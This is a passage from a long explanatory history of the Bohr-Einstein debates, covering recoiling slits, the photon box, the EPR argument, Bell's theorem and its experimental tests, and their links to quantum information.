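An experimenter can get partial information about the path and still see partial fringes. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek worked out the trade-off in 1979.

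Bohr's reply assumes that the uncertainty principle holds for the screen to defend it for the particle. That would be circular as a proof of the principle. But Einstein's objection was that quantum mechanics was incomplete because a careful experimenter could get around its limits. To answer that, Bohr only had to show that the limits hold if the theory applies to everything in the experiment.

Einstein assumed, without saying so, that an experimenter can know exactly both where a screen is and how it is moving. This was reasonable, as nobody had ever noticed quantum effects in a piece of laboratory equipment. Bohr used half-serious drawings of the apparatus to show that a screen cannot have both a definite position and a measurable recoil at once. In one, the screens are bolted to a common support, so their positions are definite but nobody can measure a recoil. In another, the first screen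 hangs from weak springs, so its recoil is measurable but its position is not definite.

The month before Einstein raised his objection, Bohr had argued in a lecture at Como that physicists cannot sharply separate atomic objects from the instruments that measure them. Einstein probably did not give Bohr this idea, but he forced him to work it out numerically for a specific case. Bohr called Einstein's criticism a valuable incentive to re-examine the subject.

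Later physicists disagreed about what destroys the fringes. Many took Bohr's reply to mean that complementarity, his term for the fact that knowing the path rules out seeing fringes, is just a consequence of the uncertainty principle. In 1991 Marlan Scully and colleagues proposed an experiment in which a detector records the path without a recoiling slit, and argued that the correlation between particle and detector is enough to remove the fringes. Others replied that some momentum must be transferred, and the controversy went on for decades. Tabish Qureshi and Radhika Vathsan showed in 2013 that the loss of fringes can be explained without the uncertainty principle even in Einstein's recoiling-slit experiment. The particle and the screen become entangled, meaning that their joint state cannot be described as a separate state for each, and this entanglement is enough to remove the fringes.

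### Slits made of single atoms

For a long time nobody could build Einstein's slit, because the kick from a photon is so small. A one-gram mirror on a spring, vibrating 100,000 times a second, has a momentum uncertainty of about 10⁻¹⁶ kg m/s even in its lowest energy state, while a photon of visible light has a momentum of about 10⁻²⁷ kg m/s. This comparison comes from *Tunable Einstein-Bohr recoiling-slit gedankenexperiment at the quantum limit* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), published in *Physical Review Letters* in December 2025. The group, from the University of Science and Technology of China, used a single rubidium atom as the slit.

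They held the atom in a tightly focused laser beam and cooled it until it was almost always in its lowest energy state. A photon that hits the atom can scatter in either of two opposite directions, and the atom recoils the other way. The two paths then meet at a half-silvered mirror, where they interfere. A stronger trap confines the atom more tightly, which makes its momentum less definite, so the recoil is harder to detect. By changing the strength of the trap, the group varied the atom's momentum uncertainty from 0.78 to 1.60 times the photon's momentum. Over this range, the formula behind the table above predicts that the fringe contrast rises from about 44 to 82 per cent. The measured contrast followed the predicted curve but was slightly lower, and the gap nearly closed once the group allowed for leftover heat in the atom.

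This method has a limit because the trap can be only so strong. The same group got past that limit in Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), *Squeezed-slit Bohr-Einstein Interferometer*, by suddenly weakening the trap, waiting about 20 microseconds and suddenly restoring it. The atom's position spread then alternately grew and shrank, while its momentum spread did the opposite. When the position spread was narrower than a resting atom's, the recoil was harder to detect and the fringes were sharper. The best contrast was 0.938, against a limit of 0.819 for a resting atom in the same trap. The 0.938 figure is inferred from a model that removes the effect of the atom's heat, but the uncorrected contrast was also higher than a resting atom at the same temperature could give.

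Fedoseev, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) at MIT used many atoms instead of one. Their paper, *Coherent and incoherent light scattering by single-atom wavepackets*, published in *Physical Review Letters* in July 2025, treated individual atoms as the two slits that scatter the light. They arranged more than 10,000 identical atoms in a regular crystal of laser light to get a measurable signal, but according to MIT's own account (2025), they still saw only five to ten photons in each cycle. Light that leaves an atom's motion unchanged interferes, and in their arrangement it cancelled out. Light that sets an atom moving carries information about the path and does not interfere, so their camera recorded this light. They studied the case where half of the photons carry path information. When they let the atoms spread out in space, the atoms recorded more about the path and the interference weakened.

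The group then switched off the lattice, and the freely floating atoms scattered light just as the trapped ones had. So the springs in Bohr's drawing make no difference, though MIT says many physicists had thought they did. None of these groups can have expected quantum mechanics to fail, since it had passed much harder tests long before. But testing an objection that Bohr had answered by the next day still corrected physicists' ideas almost a century later. *The Apparatus Strikes Back* (2026) extends the reasoning to heavy, warm apparatus, and derives a lower limit on the experimental resources needed to put a massive object in two places at once.

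### The photon box

At the next Solvay conference, in October 1930, Einstein described a box full of light with a clock inside it. At a set time the clock opens a shutter so briefly that a single photon escapes. The experimenter weighs the box before and after. The loss of mass gives the photon's energy by E = mc², apparently to any precision, and the clock gives the time of its escape. If so, the product ΔE × Δt can be arbitrarily small, contrary to the uncertainty relation.

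Bohr's reply, which he worked out overnight, was to consider how one would weigh the box. Suppose that it hangs from a spring balance, with a pointer that moves along a scale. The experimenter adds small weights until the pointer returns to zero, which takes a time T. If she reads the pointer to within Δq, the momentum of the box is uncertain by about h/Δq. She can detect a difference Δm in mass only if its weight, acting for the time T, gives the box a larger push than that. With g for the strength of gravity, this means

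h/Δq < T × g × Δm

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, implies that a clock runs faster the higher it is. If the height of the box is uncertain by Δq, then over the time T the reading of the clock becomes uncertain by

ΔT = T × g × Δq/c²

Combining the two gives ΔT > h/(c² × Δm). Since c² × Δm is the uncertainty in energy, ΔE × ΔT > h.

This is again an estimate, and Dieks and Lam (2007), in *Complementarity in the Bohr-Einstein Photon Box*, replaced it with a calculation. In their simplest case there is no spring. Once a photon of mass m has left, the forces on the box are out of balance by mg, so after a time t its momentum has changed by mgt. An uncertainty Δp in momentum therefore means an uncertainty in the photon's energy of

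ΔE = c² × Δp/(gt)

At the end of the experiment, the experimenter can measure the momentum of the box and read the clock, both exactly, because one belongs to the motion of the whole box and the other to the hands of the clock. This seems to rescue Einstein's argument. But she wants to know when the photon left, a time t earlier, so she must calculate backwards. How fast the clock ran in the meantime depended on the height of the box, and a box with a definite momentum has no definite height. Dieks and Lam found that at the moment of escape

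Δp × ΔT ≥ ħgt/(2c²)

Multiplying both sides by c²/(gt) turns the left side into ΔE × ΔT, and the strength of gravity and the waiting time cancel:

ΔE × ΔT ≥ ħ/2

They got the same result for a box on a spring, and for an experimenter who measures the box's position instead of its momentum. The resulting uncertainty is tiny in practice. To know the energy of a green photon to within one per cent, she must accept an uncertainty of about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds in when it escaped.

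Dieks and Lam point to a 1979 paper in which William Unruh and Geoffrey Opat showed that the clock formula follows from the assumption that energy has weight, which Einstein needed in order to weigh the photon. So Bohr's argument doesn't seem to require Einstein's theory of gravity, although people often say that he defeated Einstein with Einstein's own theory. It would be strange if quantum mechanics were consistent only because of a theory of gravity.

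### Whether Bohr's reply was right

Some physicists think Bohr won with a bad argument. In *The Photon-Box Bohr-Einstein Debate Demythologized*, de la Torre, Daleo and García-Mata (2000) argue that both men were wrong. They say Einstein imagined a photon with both a sharp escape time and a sharp energy, which cannot exist because even in classical physics a short pulse contains many frequencies. In their view, Bohr mixed ordinary measurement errors with quantum uncertainties, and his inequality for the weighing is not generally true. They describe quantum states of a box on a spring that violate it.

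In *On Bohr's response to the clock-in-the-box thought experiment of Einstein*, Hnizdo defends Bohr's inequality against a counterexample that leaves out the time the experimenter needs to bring the box into the required state. The last small weight added can give the box only a limited momentum, and bringing the box back to rest takes at least about one full oscillation. Together, these facts imply the inequality with a margin. Hnizdo also answers the criticism of Einstein. The thought experiment was supposed to find out whether a photon can have both a sharp energy and a sharp time of escape, so one cannot use quantum mechanics to rule out such a photon beforehand.

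Hnizdo seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, but Bohr's argument is still unclear. Schmidt (2021), in *Einstein's photon box revisited*, asks why an uncertainty that the clock builds up during the weighing should count as an uncertainty about when the photon left. Schmidt gives a tidier version, in which the pointer is read just before the photon escapes and again a quarter of an oscillation later, and describes other replies that do not need general relativity. Dieks and Lam's backward calculation also answers Schmidt's question.

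Nikolić (2012) makes a more basic criticism in *EPR before EPR*. The total energy of the box and the photon is fixed, so the two are entangled after the photon escapes. Weighing the box therefore changes the photon's state, however far away the photon is. Before the weighing, the photon has a fairly definite escape time and an indefinite energy, and afterwards the reverse is true. Nikolić concludes that Einstein and Bohr both missed this in 1930, and that gravity has nothing to do with the answer. This argument explains why the uncertainty relation had to hold, while Dieks and Lam show how it arises from the weighing and the clock. Bohr's conclusion was correct, but his explanation was incomplete.

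### What Einstein was aiming at

Einstein may not have been attacking the uncertainty relations at all. On 9 July 1931 Paul Ehrenfest, a physicist in Leiden and a close friend of both men, wrote to Bohr about a recent visit to Einstein. Einstein had told him that he had not doubted the uncertainty relations for a very long time, and that he had not invented the box to refute them. Ehrenfest wished he could keep the two "marvellous people" from talking past each other.

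The letter describes a different experiment with the same box. The experimenter weighs the box for 500 hours and bolts it down. At hour 1,000 the shutter opens, and the photon travels to a mirror half a light-year away. At hour 1,500, when the photon is long gone, she can make one of two measurements, but not both. She can open the box and read the clock to predict when the photon will return, or weigh the box again to predict the photon's energy and therefore its colour.

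According to Bohr, Einstein first used the box against the uncertainty relation and turned to this version only after losing that argument. In a lecture at Bristol in October 1931, three months after Ehrenfest's letter, Bohr was still presenting the box as a challenge to the relation. Bacciagaluppi and Crull (2024), in *Einstein on EPR*, side with Ehrenfest. They cite a 1936 letter in which Einstein recalled a forerunner of the box from 1926, a mirrored box with a single photon and a little door. He had concluded even then that a briefly opened door gives a spread of frequencies. They suggest that in 1930 he may only have wanted to be convinced of the converse, that measuring the energy exactly makes the opening of a large shutter uncertain. Howard (1990), in *Nicht sein kann was nicht sein darf*, also argues that Einstein's main worry from early on was how quantum mechanics treats separated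 systems.

Ehrenfest wrote his letter nine months after the conference, and people who have lost an argument sometimes misremember what they meant. Hendrik Casimir, who heard Einstein lecture at Leiden in the winter of 1931–32, recalled that Einstein was no longer trying to beat Heisenberg's principle, which suggests that he had once tried to. The safest conclusion is that Einstein accepted the uncertainty relations by early 1931, and that nobody can now be sure what he wanted to show in Brussels.

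Both men followed the evidence well in this episode. Bohr answered in detail an argument that alarmed him, and he recorded that Einstein helped with the analysis that defeated it. In February 1931 Einstein published a paper with Richard Tolman and Boris Podolsky that accepted the uncertainty relations. They used a variant of the box to show that quantum mechanics limits how precisely one can time even a large-scale event such as the opening of a shutter. Einstein was now making Bohr's point that the apparatus must obey quantum mechanics too. He was still dissatisfied. Casimir recalled him saying at Leiden that the theory was free of contradictions but contained "eine gewisse Härte", which Casimir translated as a certain unpalatability.

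Einstein found the choice at hour 1,500 hard to accept. By weighing the box or reading its clock, the experimenter determines whether quantum mechanics describes the distant photon as having a definite energy or a definite arrival time. Dieks and Lam found that the moment she picks for her measurement also affects how the uncertainty is divided between the two. Bohr saw no difficulty, because weighing the box and reading the clock require mutually exclusive arrangements, and the theory correctly predicts what happens in each.

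Einstein kept simplifying the example. In a letter to Ehrenfest in April 1932, he replaced the box with a particle that scatters light. Someone who measured the distant light could then predict either the particle's position or its momentum without touching it. He wrote that he therefore felt compelled to regard both as real, though he admitted that logic did not require it. *The EPR Paradox of Quantum Mechanics* (2025) cites a 1945 letter in which he remembered another version, with an observer sitting on the box. In 1935 he published the argument with Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, using two particles instead of a box.

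## The 1935 argument that quantum mechanics is incomplete, and Bell's test of it

A physical theory is correct if it agrees with experiment, and complete if it leaves nothing out. In *Can Quantum-Mechanical Description of Physical Reality Be Considered Complete?*, Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen (1935) argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete, but did not question whether it is correct. Their argument relied on an assumption that physicists could not test until John Bell, a physicist from Northern Ireland, found a way in 1964.

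### The argument, premise by premise

The paper begins by stating that a theory is complete only if every element of physical reality has a counterpart in it. Applying this condition requires a way to tell what is real, so the paper also proposes a criterion of reality. If we can predict the value of a quantity with certainty, without disturbing the system in any way, then something real corresponds to that quantity. Einstein and his co-authors allowed that there could be other ways of recognising what is real.

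Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function, and because of the uncertainty principle, no wave function gives a particle both a definite position and a definite momentum. If a particle did have both at once, its wave function would leave something out. So either quantum mechanics is incomplete or a particle never has both at once. The rest of the paper argues against the second possibility.

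The example is a pair of particles that have interacted and moved apart. Quantum mechanics allows a state in which the separation of the particles, x₂ − x₁, and their total momentum, p₁ + p₂, are both definite, although neither particle has a definite position or momentum of its own. Two quantities can be definite together if it makes no difference in which order one multiplies their operators, the mathematical objects that represent them. For the position and momentum of a single particle the order matters, because xp − px = iħ. For the pair, the two differences cancel:

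(x₂ − x₁)(p₁ + p₂) − (p₁ + p₂)(x₂ − x₁) = iħ − iħ = 0

In the paper, two particles have zero total momentum and are a fixed distance x₀ apart. An experimenter who measures the first particle's momentum as p knows that the second has momentum −p. If she instead measures the first particle's position as x, she knows that the second is at x + x₀.

She can therefore predict either the position or the momentum of the second particle with certainty, without touching it. By the criterion of reality, whichever one she predicts is real. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argue that both are real, because the particles no longer interact and nothing she does to the first can really change the second. Her choice of measurement therefore cannot create a position or a momentum in the second particle, so it must have had both all along. No wave function gives definite values for both, so they conclude that quantum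 mechanics is incomplete.

This last step relies on a hidden premise, locality, the principle that what is done to one system does not immediately affect a distant one. It is hidden because Einstein and colleagues, though they wrote it down, took it for a definition, "merely a statement of what is meant by the absence of an interaction". Physicists say that two particles interact when a force acts between them, but it is a further claim about nature that, without such a force, measuring one particle leaves the other as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument in Quantum Theory* identifies another tacit assumption, separability, which is that each of two distant particles has its own real state.

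Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen anticipated one objection. A critic could insist that two quantities are real together only if someone can measure or predict both together, which nobody can do here. But then what is real about the second particle would depend on which measurement someone made on the first, and they thought no reasonable definition of reality could allow this. They ended by saying they believed a complete theory was possible, but did not propose one.

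### Einstein's simpler version

Podolsky wrote the paper, and Einstein was disappointed with it. In a letter of 19 June 1935 to Erwin Schrödinger, the Austrian physicist who had found the basic equation for wave functions, Einstein complained that the main point was "buried by the erudition" and then gave a plainer argument. Howard quotes the letter in *Einstein on Locality and Separability*.

Einstein asked Schrödinger to imagine a ball and two closed boxes. Anyone who lifts the lids finds the ball in one box or the other. Suppose that all we can say beforehand is that the ball has a probability of one half of being in the first box. On one view, this description is incomplete, because the ball is already in a particular box and we have not said which. On another view, it is complete, because the ball is in neither box until someone looks. Einstein thought nobody could decide between these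 views without assuming that the contents of the second box do not depend on what happens to the first, which he called the separation principle. This principle excludes the second view, because on that view opening the first box would settle whether the ball is in the second.

Einstein then applied the principle to two particles, A and B, that have interacted and separated. Quantum mechanics assigns B a different wave function depending on which measurement an experimenter makes on A. By the separation principle, B's real state is the same whatever she does to A, so several wave functions describe one real state. Einstein thought a complete description would have to match reality one to one, so he concluded that the wave function is incomplete. This argument does not depend on the criterion of reality or on the claim that position and momentum are real together. A shorter argument uses position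 alone. If measuring A's position reveals B's, then B already had a position, but the wave function of the pair did not specify it.

Howard points out that the separation principle combines two ideas, separability and the claim that only influences travelling no faster than light can change a system's state. A theory might satisfy either without the other. Einstein later stated this once-hidden premise openly, as one side of a choice. In an October 1949 letter to the mathematician Lionel Cooper, printed in *The EPR Paradox of Quantum Mechanics*, he wrote that the independent existence of separated things and the completeness of the wave function "cannot be true together". He kept the first, and said that most quantum theorists tacitly gave it up to keep the second.

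Podolsky's use of two quantities had an advantage that Einstein didn't see. Wiseman, in *From Einstein's Theorem to Bell's Theorem*, points out that matching positions alone would prove nothing in a real experiment, because the source might emit pairs that already have definite, matching positions. By the uncertainty principle, such particles would have very indefinite momenta. To exclude this explanation, an experimenter must use measurements on A to predict B's position to within some σₓ and, in other runs, B's momentum to within some σₚ, with σₓ × σₚ smaller than ħ/2.

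Schrödinger took up the subject at once, introducing the term "entanglement" for the link between the two particles and working out how measurements on one can "steer" the state of the other. He doubited that the link would survive over long distances, and so suspected that quantum mechanics was wrong about separated particles. In August 1935 Einstein sent him another example, an unstable charge of gunpowder that lasts a year on average. After a year, its wave function is a blend of exploded and unexploded states, although real gunpowder is one or the other. Schrödinger replied in September with the example of a cat that lives or dies depending on whether an atom decays. These two arguments for incompleteness do not assume locality, so a failure of locality would not refute them.

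### Bohr's reply

Bohr published a reply in the same journal, under the same title. He objected that the phrase "without in any way disturbing a system" was ambiguous. He agreed that measuring A does not mechanically disturb B, but wrote that there was still "an influence on the very conditions which define the possible types of predictions" about B. As with the photon box, making one measurement rules out the other, so an experimenter who measures A's position cannot predict B's momentum. Bohr held that these conditions were part of what "physical reality" means, so one could not combine the results of two experiments that exclude each other.

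The best case for Bohr is that the paper's argument depends on locality, which he was free to reject. Without locality, being able to predict either quantity does not imply that both are real, as Einstein had in effect conceded to Ehrenfest in 1932. But Bohr never clearly said that he rejected locality. Weeks before the 1935 paper appeared, he had called it "completely incomprehensible" that an electron passing through one hole should be influenced by whether another hole is open. His point about mutually exclusive experiments also fails to answer Einstein's shorter argument, in which nobody measures momentum. To escape that argument, Bohr would have to say that B has no position until someone measures A's, which makes the reality of B depend on a distant event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that one can reliably attribute to him any coherent reply that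 defeats the argument.

Wiseman calls Bohr's reply a quagmire. A 1983 anthology reprinted it with the pages out of order, and nobody noticed before publication. When Bohr reread it in 1949, he regretted his "inefficiency of expression" but did not explain it any better. Landsman, in *When champions meet*, is more sympathetic to Bohr but reports that even Bohr's admirers disagree about what the reply means.

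Bohr's circle thought there was nothing new to answer. On 15 June 1935 Wolfgang Pauli, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote to Heisenberg that it was a disaster whenever Einstein made a public statement on the subject. But he added that he would have thought a beginning student who raised such objections "quite intelligent and promising". At Harvard, Edwin Kemble called the problem verbal and irrelevant to a physicist's work. Schrödinger told Einstein that the published replies were like answering someone who says it is bitterly cold in Chicago by saying it is very hot in Florida.

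Landsman counts this attitude among the worst errors of judgement in the history of physics. Bohr interrupted his other work to answer the objection at length. But he and his allies took it for another attack on the uncertainty relations, and so overlooked the new prediction it contained, that quantum mechanics implied strong correlations between distant particles. Nobody had yet set out to look for such correlations.

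### Von Neumann's proof and the quiet years

Physicists had another reason to think the matter closed. Anyone who agreed with Einstein might have tried to complete quantum mechanics by adding hidden variables, which are properties of a system that the quantum description leaves out. But in 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann had published a proof that this was impossible. Garisto (2025) explains in *Quantum Milestones, 1964* that von Neumann's mathematics was sound, but he had wrongly assumed that the rules of quantum mechanics also apply to hidden variables.

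In quantum mechanics, if one quantity is the sum of two others, its average is the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure the two together. The trouble came from von Neumann's requirement that hidden variables obey the same rule. If hidden variables give every quantity an exact value, each average is just that value, so the values themselves would have to add up.

An electron's spin, measured along any direction, is always +1 or −1 in suitable units. In quantum mechanics, the spin along the diagonal between the x and z directions is the sum of the spins along x and z, divided by √2. If the hidden values had to obey this rule, the diagonal spin would be 1.41, 0 or −1.41. Measurements never give these values, so hidden variables that obey the rule cannot exist. But an experimenter measures the diagonal spin with the magnet turned to a different angle, and that result need not be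 a combination of the results she would have got at other angles. The rule has to hold only for averages over many electrons.

The German mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann pointed out the flaw in von Neumann's proof in 1935, in an obscure philosophy journal. Einstein's assistant Bargmann said that Einstein also spotted it, around 1938. Neither discovery had much effect. In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm constructed a theory of the kind von Neumann had supposedly ruled out, in which particles have definite positions and a wave guides them along definite paths. It makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. Bohm didn't say where the proof went wrong, and Wiseman reports that most physicists assumed Bohm's theory must be mistaken.

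Einstein did not welcome Bohm's theory either, and called it "too cheap". In it, the motion of one particle can depend on where a distant one is at that moment, so it violates locality. In 1927 Einstein had abandoned a similar theory of his own for much the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that from then on he expected a better theory to start from quite different concepts instead of adding variables to quantum mechanics.

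*Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem* (Freire Junior, 2022) documents how physicists regarded such questions in these years. Albert Messiah's 1961 textbook assigned Bohm's theory to the philosophy of science. In 1966 Bell and Michael Nauenberg wrote that typical physicists thought others had answered these questions long ago, and that they would understand the answer themselves if they could ever spare twenty minutes. Sidney Redner, who studied citations in the *Physical Review*, called the 1935 paper a "sleeping beauty" because it was rarely cited for so long.

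Some of this neglect was reasonable, since Bohm's theory made no new predictions and a busy physicist does nothing wrong by ignoring a question that no experiment can settle. It is harder to excuse the many physicists who thought Bohr and von Neumann had settled the question, although Hermann's criticism had been in print since 1935 and Bohm's counterexample since 1952. Someone could have checked the argument in von Neumann's book in a few days, but hardly anyone thought it worth the time.

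### Bell's theorem

Bell was an exception. He worked at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and studied these questions in his spare time. He later said of Bohm's papers that in 1952 he "saw the impossible done". During a year in the United States he found the flaw in von Neumann's proof for himself, and wrote a paper that explained it and asked whether every theory with hidden variables has to violate locality, as Bohm's does. A misfiled manuscript and some unreturned mail delayed the paper until 1966, but he had already answered the question in *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox* (Bell, 1964).

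Bell used a version of the thought experiment from Bohm's 1951 textbook. A molecule with a total spin of zero splits into two atoms, which fly apart to two distant experimenters, usually called Alice and Bob. If both measure spin along the same direction, they always get opposite results. The product of their results is +1 when the results agree and −1 when they are opposite. Quantum mechanics predicts that this product will average −cos θ when the two directions differ by an angle θ.

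Bell first repeated Einstein's reasoning. Alice can predict with certainty what Bob will get along any direction by measuring her own atom along the same direction. If her choice of direction does not affect Bob's atom, his result must already have been fixed. She could have chosen any direction, so the result for every direction must have been fixed in advance. Bell did not have to assume hidden variables, because they follow from Einstein's argument if locality holds. He then asked whether any set of fixed results could reproduce the average −cos θ.

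For the cases Einstein and Bohr discussed, the answer is yes. In the 1935 example, as Wiseman notes, it is enough to suppose that the particles have definite positions and momenta all along. Bell described a similar model for spin. Each pair shares an arrow that points in a random direction. Alice gets +1 if the arrow is less than 90 degrees from the direction she has chosen, and −1 otherwise. Bob's rule is the reverse. The product of their results then averages −1 + θ/90, where θ is the angle in degrees between their chosen directions. This agrees with quantum mechanics when the two directions are the same or at right angles, but at 45 degrees the model gives −0.50 and quantum mechanics gives −0.71.

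Bell proved that no better model could close this gap. If the results are fixed in advance, and Alice's do not depend on Bob's choice or his on hers, then for any three directions a, b and c the averages must satisfy

1 + P(b, c) ≥ |P(a, b) − P(a, c)|

Let a and c be at right angles, with b halfway between them. The quantum predictions are then −0.71 for P(a, b) and P(b, c), and 0 for P(a, c). The left side is 0.29 and the right side is 0.71, so the quantum predictions violate the inequality. For almost thirty years, the debate had concerned cases in which local hidden variables and quantum mechanics agree. A test required only a different choice of angles.

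### The bound of 2

Bell derived his first inequality by assuming that measurements along the same direction always give opposite results, which no real apparatus achieves. In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt derived an inequality that does not need this assumption. Sen (2024) states it without proof in *The 1964 paper of John Bell*, but the proof is short.

Alice chooses between two directions, and Bob chooses between two others. Suppose that, for each pair of particles, the results are fixed in advance. Call Alice's results A and A′, and Bob's B and B′. Each is +1 or −1. For any pair,

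AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is zero and the second is +2 or −2. In both cases the expression equals +2 or −2, so its average over many pairs, usually called S, must lie between −2 and 2.

The derivation assumes locality by using the same A in AB and AB′, which means that Alice's result does not depend on which direction Bob chose. It also assumes that the choices of direction are independent of the fixed results. Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products on each pair, so they average each product over a different set of pairs, and these sets must be representative.

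Now let Alice measure at 0 or 90 degrees, and Bob at 45 or −45 degrees.

| Alice's direction | Bob's direction | Angle between them | Quantum average of the product | Sign in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 45° | 45° | −0.71 | + |
| 0° | −45° | 45° | −0.71 | + |
| 90° | 45° | 45° | −0.71 | + |
| 90° | −45° | 135° | +0.71 | − |

The sum is −2√2, or about −2.83. The sign depends only on how one labels the results, and 2√2 is the largest size of S that quantum mechanics allows. One can also think of this as a game that Alice and Bob win if their results differ for the first three combinations of directions and agree for the fourth. They can win at most 75 per cent of the time if the results are fixed in advance, but about 85 per cent with entangled particles. They cannot use this to send each other messages, because each of them still gets +1 half the time whatever the other does.

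### From Berkeley to the quasars

Clauser and his co-authors found no existing data that could decide between quantum mechanics and local hidden variables. The first experiments used pairs of photons, with polarisation in place of spin. Clauser and Stuart Freedman collected data for about 200 hours at Berkeley, and in 1972 reported a violation of Bell's inequality, as quantum mechanics predicts. Holt, working with Francis Pipkin at Harvard, got the opposite result in 1973.

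Physicists did more experiments to resolve the disagreement. Clauser repeated the Harvard experiment, and his result agreed with quantum mechanics. Edward Fry and Randall Thompson used a laser to produce photon pairs faster, and their 80 minutes of data also agreed with quantum mechanics, so by 1976 Holt's result was the outlier.

Few physicists were interested at the time. Bell's paper received fewer than a dozen citations in its first six years, partly because he had published it in a new journal, which closed four years later. Wiseman reports that the editor Philip Anderson accepted it partly because he thought it refuted Bohm's theory. On 2 December 1966 Léon Rosenfeld, a close associate of Bohr's, wrote to Bell: "I regard your hunting hidden parameters as a waste of your talent". Clauser had trouble finding a permanent position because American physicists doubted that he was doing "real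 physics", and Richard Feynman refused to discuss hidden variables with him. When Alain Aspect, a young French physicist, came to Bell with a plan for a better experiment, Bell asked whether he had a permanent job, which he did.

In 1981 and 1982 Aspect and his colleagues at Orsay, near Paris, published three experiments. The first improved on the American design. Aspect also used it to test an old conjecture, based on the work of the physicist Wendell Furry, that entanglement disappears after the photons have travelled some distance, in this case about 1.5 metres. The polarisers were 6.5 metres from the source, and the entanglement was still there. The second experiment recorded both possible results for each photon, and gave

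S = 2.697 ± 0.015

Quantum mechanics predicted 2.70 ± 0.05 for this apparatus, below the ideal 2.83. The measured result exceeded 2 by more than forty times its margin of error.

The third experiment was less precise but drew the most attention. In the earlier ones, the polarisers stayed in position long enough for some unknown signal to pass between them. Aspect, Jean Dalibard and Gérard Roger followed a suggestion Bell made in 1964 and used a switch that sent each photon to one of two polarisers while it was in flight. Their results again violated Bell's inequality. The three papers averaged about 27 citations each per year from 1983 to 1985. In 1984 Feynman heard Aspect speak at Caltech and wrote to him that the talk was excellent.

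Two gaps remained. The switching was periodic instead of random, so in principle the photons' behaviour could have depended on the upcoming settings. And the detectors missed most photons, so the ones they caught might not have been typical. A team under Anton Zeilinger dealt with the first gap in 1998 by changing the settings randomly, with detectors 400 metres apart. In 2015 three groups, in Delft, in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, each closed both gaps in a single experiment. The Delft group used electron spins 1.3 kilometres apart, and the others used photons and detectors that caught more than 90 per cent of them.

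A third loophole is that something in the past influenced both the particles and the choice of settings. In 2018 a group that included Zeilinger chose the settings using light from two quasars, which are very bright, distant galactic cores. The light from one had been travelling for 7.78 billion years and from the other for 12.21 billion, so any common cause would have to be older than that or lie in a small remaining part of the past. A group in Shanghai used light from nearby stars and closed all three loopholes in one experiment.

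The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious, and cites criticism of the statistics in the experiments that closed the first two gaps. It adds that a common cause could always lie further back, as far as the Big Bang, and that even a slight dependence between settings and particles would save locality. But explaining the results this way requires the colour of ancient starlight to be correlated with the behaviour of photons in a laboratory, in just the way needed to reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. Wiseman rejects this explanation because scientists could not trust any experiment if they took such a possibility seriously.

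### In what sense Einstein was mistaken

The 1935 paper got less wrong than people often suppose. Wiseman regards Einstein's later formulation as a valid theorem that at least one of three claims must be false: quantum mechanics is complete, locality holds, and distant things have a reality of their own. Nobody has refuted this. Einstein thought the first claim was false and hoped that a fuller theory would preserve the other two. Bell's theorem and the experiments testing it show that no such theory exists, so we have to give up locality or the independent reality of distant things even if quantum mechanics is incomplete.

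So the 1935 paper's mistake was in the combination of assumptions it had treated as a matter of definition. Its conclusion may still be true. Bohm's theory treats quantum mechanics as incomplete but gives up locality, and Einstein's gunpowder example still suggests that something is missing from the wave function. The assumptions were reasonable in 1935, because relativity gives good reason to think that no influence travels faster than light. The paper is therefore a strong mistaken argument, though an unusual one, because the mistake is in a premise and not clearly in the conclusion.

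Philosophers and physicists still disagree about which assumption to give up. Wiseman would rather give up locality than deny the reality of distant events, because he finds that denial close to solipsism. Howard thinks that quantum mechanics respects locality but violates separability, so that two entangled particles are not two separate systems. The derivation of the bound also assumes that each measurement has a single result. Followers of Hugh Everett deny this. They hold that every possible result occurs, and their interpretation may keep both locality and completeness.

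Others think Bohr had already answered Einstein in 1935 and the paper had no further importance. As late as 1982, the physicist Abraham Pais wrote in his biography of Einstein that it had no bearing on physics, and he did not mention Bell's theorem in connection with it. According to Landsman, most physicists believe that Bohr was right about completeness and Einstein was wrong about separated objects. The experiments partly support Bohr, since they confirmed the theory he defended and excluded the kind of replacement Einstein wanted. But Einstein had not disputed the theory's predictions in 1935, and nothing in Bohr's reply implied that a local replacement would have to make different predictions. Landsman remarks that Bell's analysis was the reply that would truly have defeated Einstein, and that even Bohr could presumably have handled the mathematics.

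Landsman thinks Einstein won his debate with Bohr on its own terms. Bohr insisted that physicists describe measuring instruments in classical terms, which leaves out most of the quantities that quantum mechanics would assign to them. Landsman thinks this makes the theory, as Bohr interpreted it, plainly incomplete. This would not have consoled Einstein much, because the theory that completes Bohr's version is quantum mechanics without his restriction, in which distant objects are still entangled.

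### The link to quantum information

Entanglement is now central to quantum information, the study of how to use quantum systems for computing and communication. Several steps from the 1935 paper to this field are well documented. Schrödinger developed the concept of entanglement in response to the paper and in letters to Einstein. Bell named the paper in his title, discussed it in his first sentence, and quoted Einstein's principle about separated systems in a footnote to explain what he meant by locality. Clauser and Aspect tested Bell's theorem. Freire Junior describes Aspect's experiments as perhaps the most direct precursors of quantum information research, which took shape about a decade later. Clauser, Aspect and Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize for this work.

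Bell's inequality has a direct application in cryptography. Two people who want to share a secret key can measure entangled particles and calculate S from some of their results. If S is greater than 2, their results were not all fixed in advance, so nobody can have had a complete list of them. They can check this even if they do not trust the manufacturer of their equipment, provided that the equipment cannot secretly transmit the results. Sen cites work on this "device-independent" cryptography from 1998 onwards. Landsman traces quantum teleportation to the 1935 paper as well. In 1993, Charles Bennett and colleagues proposed this method, which uses an entangled pair to transfer the state of one particle to another.

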